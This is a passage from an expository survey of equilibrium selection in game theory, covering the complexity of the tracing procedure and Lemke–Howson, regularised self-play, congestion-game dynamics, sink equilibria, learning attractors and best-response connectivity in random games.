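If the known start is 000, 110, 010 and 111 are all correct answers, because each is an end of a line. Anyone can check an answer by looking at the node's neighbours.

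Now suppose the task is to find the other end of the line that starts at 000. The only correct answer is 110. Looking at its neighbours confirms that 110 is an end, but not that it is connected to 000. Confirming the connection means following the line, which may be exponentially long.

Papadimitriou showed in 1994 that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete. Goldberg outlines the argument in the survey of PPAD. For any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, each node represents a complete snapshot of the computer, including its memory, and an arrow leads from each snapshot to the next. Each node can have at most one incoming arrow, so the computer has to be reversible, meaning that each snapshot also determines the one before it. Any computation with polynomial memory can be made reversible by storing some carefully chosen earlier snapshots. The line from the initial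 snapshot then ends at the final one, which contains the answer. Finding the other end of this line is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE, whereas some other end may give no information about the computation.

### Turning the line into a game

To turn the network into a game, Goldberg and colleagues first draw its lines as thin tubes inside a cube. They then define a function F₁ that shifts each point of the cube slightly. Outside the tubes, F₁ shifts every point in the same direction, toward one corner. The shifts cancel only at the tube ends other than the known start, so F₁ has its fixed points there. A second function, F₀, has no tubes and only one fixed point, close to the corner where the known line starts.

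Outside the tubes, F₀ and F₁ shift each point in the same direction, so no mixture of them has a fixed point there. As F₀ gradually changes into F₁, the path of fixed points therefore stays in the tube where it starts. The only fixed point of F₁ in that tube is at its far end, which is the end of the line that starts at the known node.

The cube needs three dimensions so that the tubes can pass one another. In a plane, lines would have to cross, and the usual way of handling a crossing reconnects them. This keeps the same set of ends but can change which end is joined to which start. That doesn't matter for the PPAD problem, where any end is acceptable, but this proof would fail because it needs each start to stay joined to its original end.

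The game then simulates these functions with players who act as arithmetic gates, much as in the proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Another player acts as a switch, and as its probability of playing 1 rises from 0 to 1, the function that the others simulate changes from F₀ to F₁. Goldberg and colleagues convert this game into a two-player game. As tracing proceeds, a small bonus that holds the switch at 0 shrinks to zero, so the switch moves from 0 to 1. The equilibrium at the end of the path encodes the far end of the line.

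In this construction, G₀ gives each player a payoff of 1 for their first action and 0 for any other, whereas Harsanyi's G₀ comes from a prior. Goldberg and colleagues show that the result still holds with a uniform prior. They give each player an extra action that always carries a penalty of 10 for the player who uses it, so nobody ever plays it. But the uniform prior gives it some probability, and its effect on the opponent's payoffs makes the opponent's first action their best response to the prior, which recreates the simple G₀.

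Finding the traced equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding the one with the highest total payoff, since PSPACE contains NP. The uniqueness of the answer does not make the search easier, because someone applying the rule has to find one particular equilibrium and may have no quick way to recognise it, rather than stopping at whichever equilibrium turns up first. This is also a problem for the rule's original purpose, since in the hard games, players who all know the rule and share the same prior may still be unable to work out which equilibrium to expect.

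### Changes of direction and the Lemke–Howson algorithm

Along the path of equilibria from t = 0 to t = 1, t sometimes falls. As t rises, the equilibrium that the procedure is following may merge with another and disappear. The path then continues along the other equilibrium, with t falling, until it turns round again. This fits badly with the idea that players gradually replace their prior with experience, because they would sometimes have to go back to trusting the prior more.

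Goldberg and colleagues proved that this can happen exponentially often. They changed F₁ in two thin layers of the cube, making its shifts ten times larger in one layer and ten times smaller in the other. At a fixed point, the shifts of F₀ and F₁ have to cancel. This takes little weight on F₁ where its shifts are large, so t is at most 1/4 there, and much more weight where they are small, so t is at least 3/4. The tube passes through both layers exponentially many times, so t has to move back and forth between these ranges.

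PSPACE-completeness rules out every polynomial-time method unless P = PSPACE, whereas a long path would show only that following the path is slow.

The same is true of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which dates from 1964 and is the best-known method for finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. It can also be described as a homotopy method. It starts by adding a bonus to the payoff of any one action, large enough to make that action dominant. The new game has an obvious equilibrium, in which one player chooses that action and the other plays a best response. The algorithm then follows the equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero, letting the bonus grow again whenever the path turns back.

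With n actions per player, the algorithm can start from any of 2n actions, and different starting actions may lead to different equilibria. Savani and von Stengel had already shown that the algorithm can take exponentially many steps. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding any of the equilibria it could reach is PSPACE-complete. Their game contains two copies of the hard game, so wherever the bonus is placed, at least one copy does not receive it and encodes the answer.

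### Typical games and other selection rules

The algorithm does much better on random games. Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, ran it on games with uniformly random payoffs and found that the average number of steps grew roughly as the seventh power of the number of actions. Much of this growth came from unlucky starting actions. In 100,000 trials with 40 actions per player, the best starting action always led to an equilibrium within 12 steps. When they gave up on each start after a fixed number of steps and tried the next one, the average number of steps grew only linearly, and they could solve games with well over 1,000 actions per player. Restarting works only if any equilibrium is acceptable, because a selection rule fixes the starting point.

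In *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) proved that finding any one equilibrium stays PPAD-hard even after random noise of a constant size has changed every payoff, so the difficulty of that task doesn't depend on finely tuned payoffs. These findings leave open how hard it is to find the traced equilibrium in a typical game. The proof of PSPACE-completeness also requires more precision as the game grows, so it doesn't cover agents that ignore all gains below some fixed size.

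The theorem doesn't apply to every selection rule or every kind of game either. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, studied games in which the players earn something only if they all choose the same action. They replace the prior with a term in each player's payoff that rewards randomising. Everyone starts by randomising evenly, and the weight on the actual payoffs then increases. With two players, the path leads to the action with the largest sum of square roots of the two payoffs, provided there is no tie, so one can find the selected action without following the path.

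The square of that sum is a + b + 2√(ab), where a and b are the two players' payoffs, so the rule is a compromise between the total payoff and the product of the payoffs. In these games, with two actions, the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, a standard measure of safety when players are unsure of each other. For example, the rule prefers payoffs of (8, 8) to (16, 1), although the total is lower. It also prefers (16, 1) to (5, 5), although the product is lower. With three players the square-root rule can fail, but comparing one easily computed number per action still identifies the selected equilibrium.

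Researchers also continue to improve path-following methods for practical use. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for games played move by move on a tree. It avoids listing every complete plan, of which there may be exponentially many, and was faster than the earlier method in the paper's experiments. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, which concerns the worst case.

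### Choosing an equilibrium through a reference policy

A similar selection problem arises when a program learns a game by playing against itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same expected result, but there may be infinitely many. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, compared standard learning algorithms on small games of this kind and found that they settled on different equilibria.

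Regularised self-play is a family of algorithms that penalise a program for moving away from a reference policy, which gives a probability for each action in each situation. The program regularly resets the reference to its current policy. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level, learned this way. If the reference starts out uniform, the program tends to reach the most random equilibrium. Leal also tested this on 180 randomly generated games. Regularised self-play and a rival algorithm both converged in 162 of them. Regularised self-play reached the most random equilibrium in all 162, while the rival usually converged somewhere less random.

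In a September 2026 follow-up, *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal tested whether one can choose the equilibrium by choosing the reference. The main experiments used Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and four small matrix games, such as matching pennies with an added safe action. In equilibrium, the first player in Kuhn poker can bluff with the lowest card with any probability from 0 to 1/3. The method is to set the reference to the desired equilibrium and then train the program, resetting the reference to the current policy at regular intervals.

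The learned policies differed from the requested equilibrium by 0.007 on average, measured on a coordinate such as the probability of bluffing. Their median exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses, was 0.00005. The starting policy made little difference. The program ended at a bluffing probability of 0.30 when it started at 0.05 with a reference of 0.30, and at 0.05 when those two values were swapped.

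This result is partly expected, because a player who follows a reference that is already an equilibrium plays a best response and incurs no penalty. Neither player therefore has a reason to move. The experiments also show that learning reaches that equilibrium from other starting points, and that resetting the reference does not undo the choice. But the method requires knowing the desired equilibrium in advance. When the fixed reference was not an equilibrium, the learned policies had an exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25. They lay close to the equilibrium nearest to the reference in relative entropy, but this is an observed pattern that Leal has not proved.

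Leal also reports several failures. In one game, requests near the edge of the range missed their target. Asking for 0.32, for example, gave a different equilibrium, at about 0.19. With the default step size, learning in some games either did not converge or ended at different equilibria in different runs. All the games were tiny, with at most 12 decision points, and the program computed every payoff exactly instead of estimating it from play.

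The reference policy resembles the prior in the tracing procedure, because both are starting points that influence which equilibrium is reached. This is only an analogy, since no theorem establishes that regularised self-play reaches the equilibrium that tracing would select. The PSPACE result also doesn't apply to the two-player zero-sum games in these experiments, which are easy to solve. All equilibria of such a game are equally good against an opponent who plays a best response. The experiments therefore don't test whether a reference policy could lead the ten agents to all-cautious instead of all-fast, a choice that changes what everyone earns.

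## Following self-interested moves in congestion games

Players who follow no selection rule may still reach an equilibrium if each switches action whenever that makes them better off. The best-studied setting for this process is congestion games, where the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. A player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources they choose.

Suppose three drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes 5 minutes with one driver on it, 20 with two and 35 with three. Road B takes 15, 22 and 30.

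| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Total minutes | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 30 | 90 | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 49 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 55 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 35 | – | 105 | 60 |

If all three drivers start on B, one of them can save 25 minutes by switching to A. One of the other two can then save 2 minutes by switching too. After that nobody gains by switching, because the driver on B would need 35 minutes on A, and each driver on A would need 22 minutes on B.

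The last column gives the potential function that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973:

Φ = Σₑ [dₑ(1) + dₑ(2) + … + dₑ(nₑ)],

where nₑ is the number of players on resource e and dₑ(j) is its delay with j players. With two drivers on A and one on B, this is (5 + 20) + 15 = 40. A player who leaves a resource removes the last term of its sum, which is exactly the delay that the player had there. Joining a resource adds a term equal to the delay that the player will have there. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the mover's own cost, here by 25 and then by 2. Since every improving move lowers it and there are finitely many profiles, the moves must end, and they can end only at a pure equilibrium.

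As in the ten-agent game, a move that improves the potential can leave the players worse off overall. The second switch shortens the mover's trip by 2 minutes and that of the driver left on B by 7, but it lengthens the trip of the driver already on A by 15. Total travel time rises from 49 minutes to 55, although the potential falls.

Rosenthal's argument also works when a resource becomes more attractive as more players use it, so it covers the ten-agent game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later showed that every potential game has the same structure as some congestion game.

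### How many moves it takes

*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. Its basic reduction starts from a problem in which true-or-false variables are grouped into weighted clauses of three. A clause's weight counts as a penalty if all three variables have the same value. The task is to assign values so that changing any one variable would not reduce the total penalty.

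In the game, each variable is a player who chooses true or false. Each clause has one resource for "true" and one for "false", and players use the resource that matches their choice in every clause they belong to. A resource's delay is the clause's weight if all three players use it, and zero otherwise. A player who switches to lower their own total delay lowers the total penalty by the same amount, so the equilibria are exactly the assignments that the original problem asks for.

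The problem stays PLS-complete when all players have the same options, and also when the resources are roads in a network and each driver has their own start and destination. It is easy when all drivers in a network share one start and one destination. A planner can then replace each road with n one-driver lanes that have delays dₑ(1), dₑ(2) and so on, and use a standard algorithm to route all the drivers so that the sum of the delays on the lanes used is as small as possible. This minimises the potential, so the routing is an equilibrium.

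Fabrikant and colleagues also showed that some congestion games have starting profiles from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

However, such games need an enormous range of delays. With n players, m resources and whole-number delays of at most D, the potential is at most nmD, and every improving move lowers it by at least 1. A hundred drivers on fifty roads with delays of up to 120 minutes would therefore reach an equilibrium after at most 600,000 improving moves. The bound is exponential only if some delays are exponentially large, such as 2¹⁰⁰, which can be written in 101 binary digits.

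If each player uses a single resource, n players sharing m resources reach an equilibrium within n²m improving moves, however large the delays are. To see this, replace every delay by its rank among the at most nm delays in the game. Each improving move still lowers the potential, which is now at most n²m. In *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006) proved a polynomial bound on best-response moves for matroid games, a broader family that includes games in which each player may use any k resources from their own list. Exponentially long sequences arise in games with more complicated options, such as routes made up of several roads.

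### Which equilibrium the players can reach

The three drivers have three equilibria, since any one of them may be alone on B. Starting with all three on B, the drivers can reach each of them. But once driver 1 moves to A, she never gains by moving back, so the drivers can no longer reach the equilibrium where she is alone on B.

In large games this is very hard to work out. Three theorems address slightly different versions of the question:

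- Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding any equilibrium reachable from a given profile by improving moves is PSPACE-complete.
- Skopalik and Vöcking (2008), in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, proved the same for approximate equilibria, when players move only if they can reduce their cost by at least a given factor.
- Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, considered play in which the move that lowers the potential most always comes next. Deciding whether play ends at a given profile is PSPACE-complete, even if every player has only two strategies.

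The first result shows how much the starting point matters, since finding any equilibrium at all is only a PLS problem. As with the end-of-the-line problem, checking that a profile is an equilibrium does not show that it is connected to the starting point.

A planner may want to know whether some sequence of improving moves leads from the current profile to a particular equilibrium. This question is also in PSPACE, because a computer can explore the possible moves using only a small amount of memory. The theorems above, as stated, do not settle whether it is PSPACE-hard, because they are about either finding any reachable equilibrium or play in which a fixed rule decides who moves next.

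### When players ignore small gains

Drivers may not bother to change route to save a few seconds. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of α. Skopalik and Vöcking proved that finding such an equilibrium is still PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α above 1.

Scheder and Tantow found a much shorter proof. Their players again choose values for the variables of a formula, and each clause is a resource that causes a delay only when those values violate it. The delays grow by a factor of 1 + α from one clause to the next, so for α = 2 they are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A player who satisfies the clause with delay 27 may violate all the clauses with smaller delays, but those delays add up to only 13, so the player's total delay still falls by more than half. Every improvement in this game is large, so requiring players to ignore small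 gains rules out no moves.

An approximate minimum of the potential may not be an approximate equilibrium, although such a minimum can be found in polynomial time for every problem in PLS. The potential adds up everyone's delays, so a player with a very small delay may be able to reduce it a thousandfold while barely changing the total.

Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair identified an important class of games where play does settle quickly. Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues (2011), in *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays*, give the exact statement. All players must have the same options, and one extra user may multiply a resource's delay by at most β. Players move only if they can reduce their cost by more than a fraction ε, and the player with the largest gain goes first. From any starting profile, the number of moves is then at most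 proportional to

(nβ/ε) · log(nmD).

With 100 players, β = 2, ε = 0.1 and nmD = 10¹², this is about 55,000, up to a constant factor. The largest delay D enters only through its logarithm, because each move lowers the potential by a substantial fraction.

The conditions on the players and on the delays both matter. Skopalik and Vöcking constructed games in which extra users increase delays only gradually, but players have different options. From some profile in these games, every sequence of sufficiently large improvements to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long. Magniez and colleagues showed that if some delays are negative, finding an approximate equilibrium becomes PLS-complete again, even when all players have the same options. A negative delay can represent a payment from an authority to encourage use of a resource.

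A planner who can choose the starting profile and the order of moves can do better. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, found a polynomially long sequence of best responses that leads to an approximate equilibrium when delays grow linearly with the number of users. No player can then reduce their cost by a factor of more than 2 + ε. The sequence works as follows:

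1. Each player starts with the resources that would be best if nobody else were playing.
2. The planner sorts the players into blocks according to what they would pay in that case, with the highest costs first.
3. In each phase, players in the current block move only if they can reduce their cost by a factor of slightly more than 2. Players in the next block move for almost any gain.
4. When the phase ends, the current block stops moving for good.

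Players in later blocks have such small costs that their moves hardly affect players in earlier blocks. This doesn't contradict the exponentially long sequences, which begin from unfavourable profiles. The method also works for delays that grow as a fixed power of the number of users, but with a worse guarantee.

### When players may randomise

Finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one, since a pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete in general congestion games. Their construction relied on interactions among five players at once and didn't cover games where the options are routes through a network.

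*The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, September 2026) proves the same for network congestion games, even if every road's delay is proportional to its traffic. The paper also proves it for network coordination games, in which each link gives the same payoff to the two players it joins, and a player's total payoff is the sum over their links. The ten agents have the same incentives as players in a network coordination game where every pair is linked, and their game is easy only because the agents are interchangeable.

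The proof starts from a CLS-complete problem about finding a point where a quadratic function has no direction of improvement. The function may contain squares such as x², but a player's expected payoff can't contain the square of that player's own probability. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore represent each variable by two players and replace x² with the product xy. This works only if the two players choose the same probability, so the construction adds control players. If the relevant control player randomises, the two players' probabilities must agree and give a solution. If all the control players use pure strategies, their choices solve a separate search problem over a fine grid, which also gives a solution.

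In these coordination games, finding a proper equilibrium is CLS-complete too, so it is probably easier than in polytope games, where it is NP-hard.

### Games without a potential

Rosenthal's argument fails if a lorry slows a road more than a car does, or if the same traffic delays some drivers more than others. Improving moves may then cycle. Suppose there are two roads, and a pursuer wants to be on the same road as an evader, who wants to be on a different road from the pursuer. In each of the four profiles, exactly one player gains by switching, so play cycles through all four forever.

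These four profiles form a sink equilibrium, since play can get from any of them to any other but never leave them. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced the idea in 2005. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, and a sink with a single profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. If players make improving moves in random order, they reach a sink with probability 1 and then keep returning to each of its profiles.

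Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given profile belongs to a sink equilibrium in congestion games where players have different weights or delay functions, in anonymous games with a fixed number of actions, and in several other families of succinct games. It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether such a game has a sink with more than one profile, in which case random play may never settle down.

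Their proof builds a game whose players simulate a Turing machine with limited memory. Some players' actions record the machine's internal state, the position of its head and the symbols on its tape. Other players enforce the order of moves, so that one round of improving moves carries out one step of the computation. If the computation rejects its input, the machine halts and the game reaches a pure equilibrium. Otherwise, the machine erases its tape and starts again. The starting profile is therefore in a sink exactly when the machine runs forever.

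This difficulty does not require huge numbers, unlike the long sequences in congestion games. In the anonymous games of Mirrokni and Skopalik, every payoff is 0, 1 or 2. Approximate mixed equilibria of such games are easy to compute, but an analyst who finds one might still be unable to tell where play will go. Estimating a profile's long-run probability is also hard. That probability is zero if the profile lies outside every sink, so even approximating it to within some factor would answer the original question. These games are specially built, though, and players tend to reach an equilibrium much more easily in randomly drawn games.

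### Computing sinks from a payoff table

Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Swim till You Sink* that a computer given the full payoff table can find all the sink equilibria in time nearly proportional to the table's size. They also gave an algorithm for the probability that play from a given profile ends in each sink.

The algorithm treats play as a random walk. From each profile, the walk takes an improving move with probability proportional to the mover's gain. If h(s) is the probability of ending in a particular sink from profile s, then

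h(s) = Σₜ p(s, t) · h(t),

where p(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t, and h equals 1 inside that sink and 0 inside the others. Standard methods solve these equations quickly.

In the ten-agent game, when exactly seven agents are cautious and three are fast, any agent can gain 0.05 by switching strategy. The walk therefore goes toward all-cautious with probability 0.3 and toward all-fast with probability 0.7. If all 1,024 profiles are equally likely as starting points, play ends at all-fast about 91% of the time.

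Moves that leave the mover's payoff unchanged are the main difficulty. Hakim and colleagues allow them with a vanishingly small probability, so the walk may enter a group of profiles that it can leave only by such a move. It stays there so long that its point of entry no longer matters, so the algorithm merges the group into one node and computes where the walk is likely to leave. It repeats this until no such groups remain. The running time grows no faster than the number of possible moves raised to the power 4/3.

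For learners that start from mixed strategies, the researchers relied on simulation, running a noisy learning process from randomly drawn starting points. They used a laptop to test random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 strategies per player. They judged the estimated distribution to have converged when it differed by less than 1% from the average at the end of the run. An estimate that meets this criterion has settled but may still be wrong.

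The PSPACE results still hold, because they concern succinct games, whose full payoff tables can be exponentially larger than their descriptions. Hakim and colleagues leave open whether one can do well on such games in practice.

### Learners who adjust gradually

So far, players have switched one at a time from one definite action to another. Learning agents more often randomise and all adjust their probabilities at once. The standard model is the replicator dynamic, in which the probability x of an action changes at the rate

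dx/dt = x · (the action's expected payoff − the player's average payoff).

Replicator dynamics is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a common no-regret method. The long-run outcomes of such a process are its attractors. An attractor is a set of mixed profiles that play converges to from every nearby starting point, and that contains no smaller set with this property.

Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one and that every sink belongs to an attractor, which would let us find the outcomes of learning from the graph of improving moves. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved the conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025).

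The counterexamples use a local source, which is a profile in a sink equilibrium that every player gains by leaving when only some of the players' actions are considered. If several players leave it together, they can reach mixed profiles that single moves never lead to.

The core of their three-player example is a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and everyone earns 0 otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any player gains by switching to 1. After that switch, no one gains by moving, so no sequence of improving moves from (0, 0, 0) reaches (1, 1, 1), where everyone also earns 1.

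Now suppose that all three players choose 1 with the same small probability w. A player does better with 1 whenever the other two agree, which happens with probability w² + (1 − w)². This is above ½ unless w is exactly ½, so all three shift toward 1 together, and w changes at the rate

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

Play approaches w = ½ and stops there, but any increase in w, however small, sends it on to (1, 1, 1). An attractor must draw in all nearby play, so any attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must also contain the mixed profile at ½ and therefore (1, 1, 1). The full game has further actions that put (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) in different sinks, so any attractor that contains the first sink must also contain the second.

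The existence of that route does not mean that learners would usually take it, because the crossing requires the players to stay almost exactly in step. If player 1's probability passes ½ before the others', the other two start to move back toward 0, and play in the small game ends at (1, 0, 0). Biggar and Papadimitriou also built a two-player example, where the route from one sink to the other passes through a chain of mixed profiles.

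They also found a condition that guarantees that a sink corresponds to an attractor in two-player games. It must hold for every two-by-two block of the payoff table with exactly three of its four profiles in the sink. From the profile diagonally opposite the missing one, each player can switch to one of the other two. The players' gains from these two switches, counting losses as negative, must add up to zero or less. A computer can check this quickly, and the condition holds in all two-player zero-sum and potential games. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that sinks consisting of a single cycle are attractors whatever the sizes of the gains.

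Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, extended this work to a broad class of no-regret learners. If a set of mixed profiles is stable under such learning, no improving move leads out of the pure profiles it contains. The converse holds for sets of all combinations of certain actions, but not in general. They constructed a three-player game in which no improving move leaves a set of profiles, yet learners who start close to the set drift away. A designer who knows only which outcomes each agent prefers may therefore be unable to predict what the agents will learn, which can also depend on how strong those preferences are.

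For the ten agents, the graph of improving moves does give the right answer. Both all-fast and all-cautious are strict equilibria, and under these learning rules every strict equilibrium attracts learners who start close enough to it. If all ten follow the replicator dynamic and start with the same probability of caution, the threshold between the two outcomes is again 13/18.

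## Paths between equilibria in randomly drawn games

Theorists built the hard games in the previous sections to be hard. Drawing games at random shows what games are usually like. For each player and each combination of the other players' actions, the k profiles that differ only in that player's action form a line. One profile on the line is chosen uniformly at random to be the player's best response, and the other k − 1 have arrows to it. Drawing a game with ten players and two actions each takes 5,120 coin tosses, one per line.

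In a random game with n players and k actions each, a profile is a pure equilibrium if every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. This has probability 1/kⁿ, and there are kⁿ profiles, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average. With many players, about 37% of games have none, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. *Pure ϵ-equilibrium in random games* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) proves that, for any fixed ϵ > 0, almost all large random games have a pure ϵ-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ϵ by switching actions.

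### Connected games

Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead from every profile that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. They consider games without ties, where no player is ever indifferent between two actions.

For example, suppose three agents sit in a ring, and each earns 1 if it uses the same protocol as the agent before it and 0 otherwise. Agent 2 wants to match agent 1, agent 3 wants to match agent 2, and agent 1 wants to match agent 3. Write CFF when agent 1 is cautious and the other two are fast. The best-response graph has eight nodes. FFF and CCC are equilibria and have no outgoing arrows. The other six form a cycle:

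CFF → CCF → FCF → FCC → FFC → CFC → CFF

Each of these six profiles also has a second arrow, which leads to FFF if one agent is cautious and to CCC if two are. Play that starts anywhere on the cycle can therefore reach either equilibrium by following the cycle to a profile whose second arrow leads there, so the game is connected.

Johnston and colleagues proved that this is typical of games with many players. Among random games that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected is at most e^(−cn) for some constant c > 0, if the number of actions is at most a small constant times √(n/log n). The connected share also tends to 1 among games with at least two pure equilibria, the only ones where moving between equilibria is possible. The researchers simulated 10,000 random games at each of several sizes, and nearly all were connected, even with fairly few players and actions.

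Games without cycles, which include all potential games, are extremely rare by comparison. If we fix the actions of all but two players in a game with two actions per player, the four remaining profiles form a square, which is a cycle with probability 1/8. A ten-player game contains 1,280 such squares that have no arrows in common, so the chance that none is a cycle is (7/8)¹²⁸⁰, less than 1 in 10⁷⁴.

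### Why many players make a game connected

A typical profile wins about n/k of its n lines, so it has many arrows leading in along the lines it wins and many leading out along the lines it loses. Johnston and colleagues call such profiles good and show that all but an exponentially small fraction of profiles are good. Each good profile has paths to and from many others. In a grid with this many dimensions, two large sets of profiles almost always have a path between them, so there is a path from any good profile to any other.

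The remaining step is to connect the unusual profiles to this core. A profile that isn't an equilibrium has at least one outgoing arrow, and with high probability it can reach at least n/2 profiles, one of which leads to a good profile. An equilibrium is the best profile on each of its lines, so at least n profiles point directly to it, and a good profile can reach one of these. There is therefore a path from any non-equilibrium profile to any equilibrium, passing through the core.

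### Few players with many actions

When only a few players each have a huge number of actions, almost every profile is one where no player is playing a best response. No arrows lead to such a profile, so the argument above fails. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) found in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* that a small share of these games stay unconnected however many actions there are.

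We can see why by working backwards from an equilibrium. It wins n lines, and every other profile on those lines leads to it. Some of these profiles win further lines, and the other profiles on those lines lead to the equilibrium in two steps, and so on. A line has k − 1 other profiles. Each of these profiles lies on n − 1 further lines and wins each of them with probability 1/k, so each line adds about n − 1 new lines on average. The lines multiply like a family tree in which each person's number of children follows a Poisson distribution with mean n − 1. If all n branches die out early, only a few lines lead to the equilibrium and most profiles can't reach it.

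| Players | New lines per line, on average | Chance that one branch dies out | Chance that all branches die out | Share of games not connected (ζₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.203 | 0.0084 | 0.0132 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.000013 | 0.00002 |

The last column gives the limit as the number of actions grows, among games with a pure equilibrium. Let p be the chance that all branches die out. With three or more players, the numbers of isolated and well-connected equilibria behave like independent Poisson variables with means p and 1 − p. A game is connected if it has none of the former and at least one of the latter, so

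1 − ζₙ = e^(−p) · (1 − e^(p−1)) / (1 − e^(−1)),

where the denominator is the chance that the game has a pure equilibrium.

The proof also uses cycles to show that every profile can reach the well-connected equilibria. If the first two players take turns to best-respond while everyone else stays fixed, they will often go round a long cycle. At some profiles on that cycle a third player gains by moving, which puts the first two in a different two-player game with its own cycles. At least 1% of these two-player games contain a cycle that is long enough and easy enough to enter for the proof to use. With high probability, play can move from any such cycle to any other, and together these cycles serve as the core.

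In a two-player game, there is no third player whose move could break a cycle. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, note that each action has exactly one best response, so once the players start taking turns, the rest of play is determined. They show that a random game has about ½ log k cycles on average, counting each pure equilibrium as a cycle, and that the longest cycle has length of order √k. These results depend on players choosing only best responses. If players may make any improving move, almost all two-player games with a pure equilibrium and many actions have a path from every profile to some pure equilibrium.

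Johnston and colleagues also combined their two proofs to show that the connected share tends to 1 as players are added, however many actions each player has. The combined theorem doesn't guarantee exponentially fast convergence.

### What a single push can do

In a game without ties, players at an equilibrium stay there because no best response leads out of it. If an outsider gets one player to deviate, that player would gain by switching back, so the new profile is not an equilibrium. In a connected game, best responses can lead from that profile to every pure equilibrium. An outsider who also decides who moves next can therefore bring about any of them, and every move after the first is in the mover's own interest. In the ring, the outsider makes agent 1 cautious at FFF, then lets agent 2 and then agent 3 move, which leads to CCC. Newton (2024), in *Conventions & social choice in large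 games*, announced a proof with Ryoji Sawa that one deviation is enough in almost all large games.

This also has a drawback for anyone who wants agents to stay at a good equilibrium, because one agent's mistake at CCC opens a path to FFF in the same way.

The outcome depends heavily on the order of moves. If agent 1 moves first after the push, it switches back. If the next mover is chosen at random among the agents who would gain, play reaches CCC with probability 1/3. In a ring of ten agents the chance is only 1/10, although that game is also connected. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) compared random turns with a fixed rotation in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*. With random turns, play reaches a pure equilibrium in almost all large random games that have one. With a fixed rotation, the share of games in which it does so approaches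 zero as the games get larger, because play can follow only one path from each start and that path usually ends in a cycle.

Players can supply the randomness themselves. Under best response with inertia, each player independently plays a best response to the last round's actions with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats their own action. Any given player has some chance of being the only one to move in a round, so play may follow any path in the best-response graph. Peyton Young showed in 2004 that this rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever every profile has a path to one, as in all connected games. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had proved that no rule using so little information succeeds in every game with a pure equilibrium, but the exceptions are exponentially rare in random games with many players.

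Ties between payoffs make it easier to reach some equilibrium but may make a particular one unreachable. If 100 players each have two actions and a coin toss sets every payoff to 0 or 1, the game has about 4 × 10¹⁷ pure equilibria. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024) proved in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* that in large two-action games with ties, best responses in random order almost always reach a pure equilibrium before they enter a trap (a sink equilibrium with more than one profile). However, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) observe in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* that some of these equilibria may not be accessible from a given starting profile.

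### Long paths and structured games

Connectedness puts no useful limit on how long a path takes. With thirty players and two actions there are about a billion profiles, and only 30 of them are one move away from a given equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues expect best response with inertia to take exponentially long. An outsider who controls the order of moves might do better, but would first have to find a short path, and the theorem gives no method for finding one.

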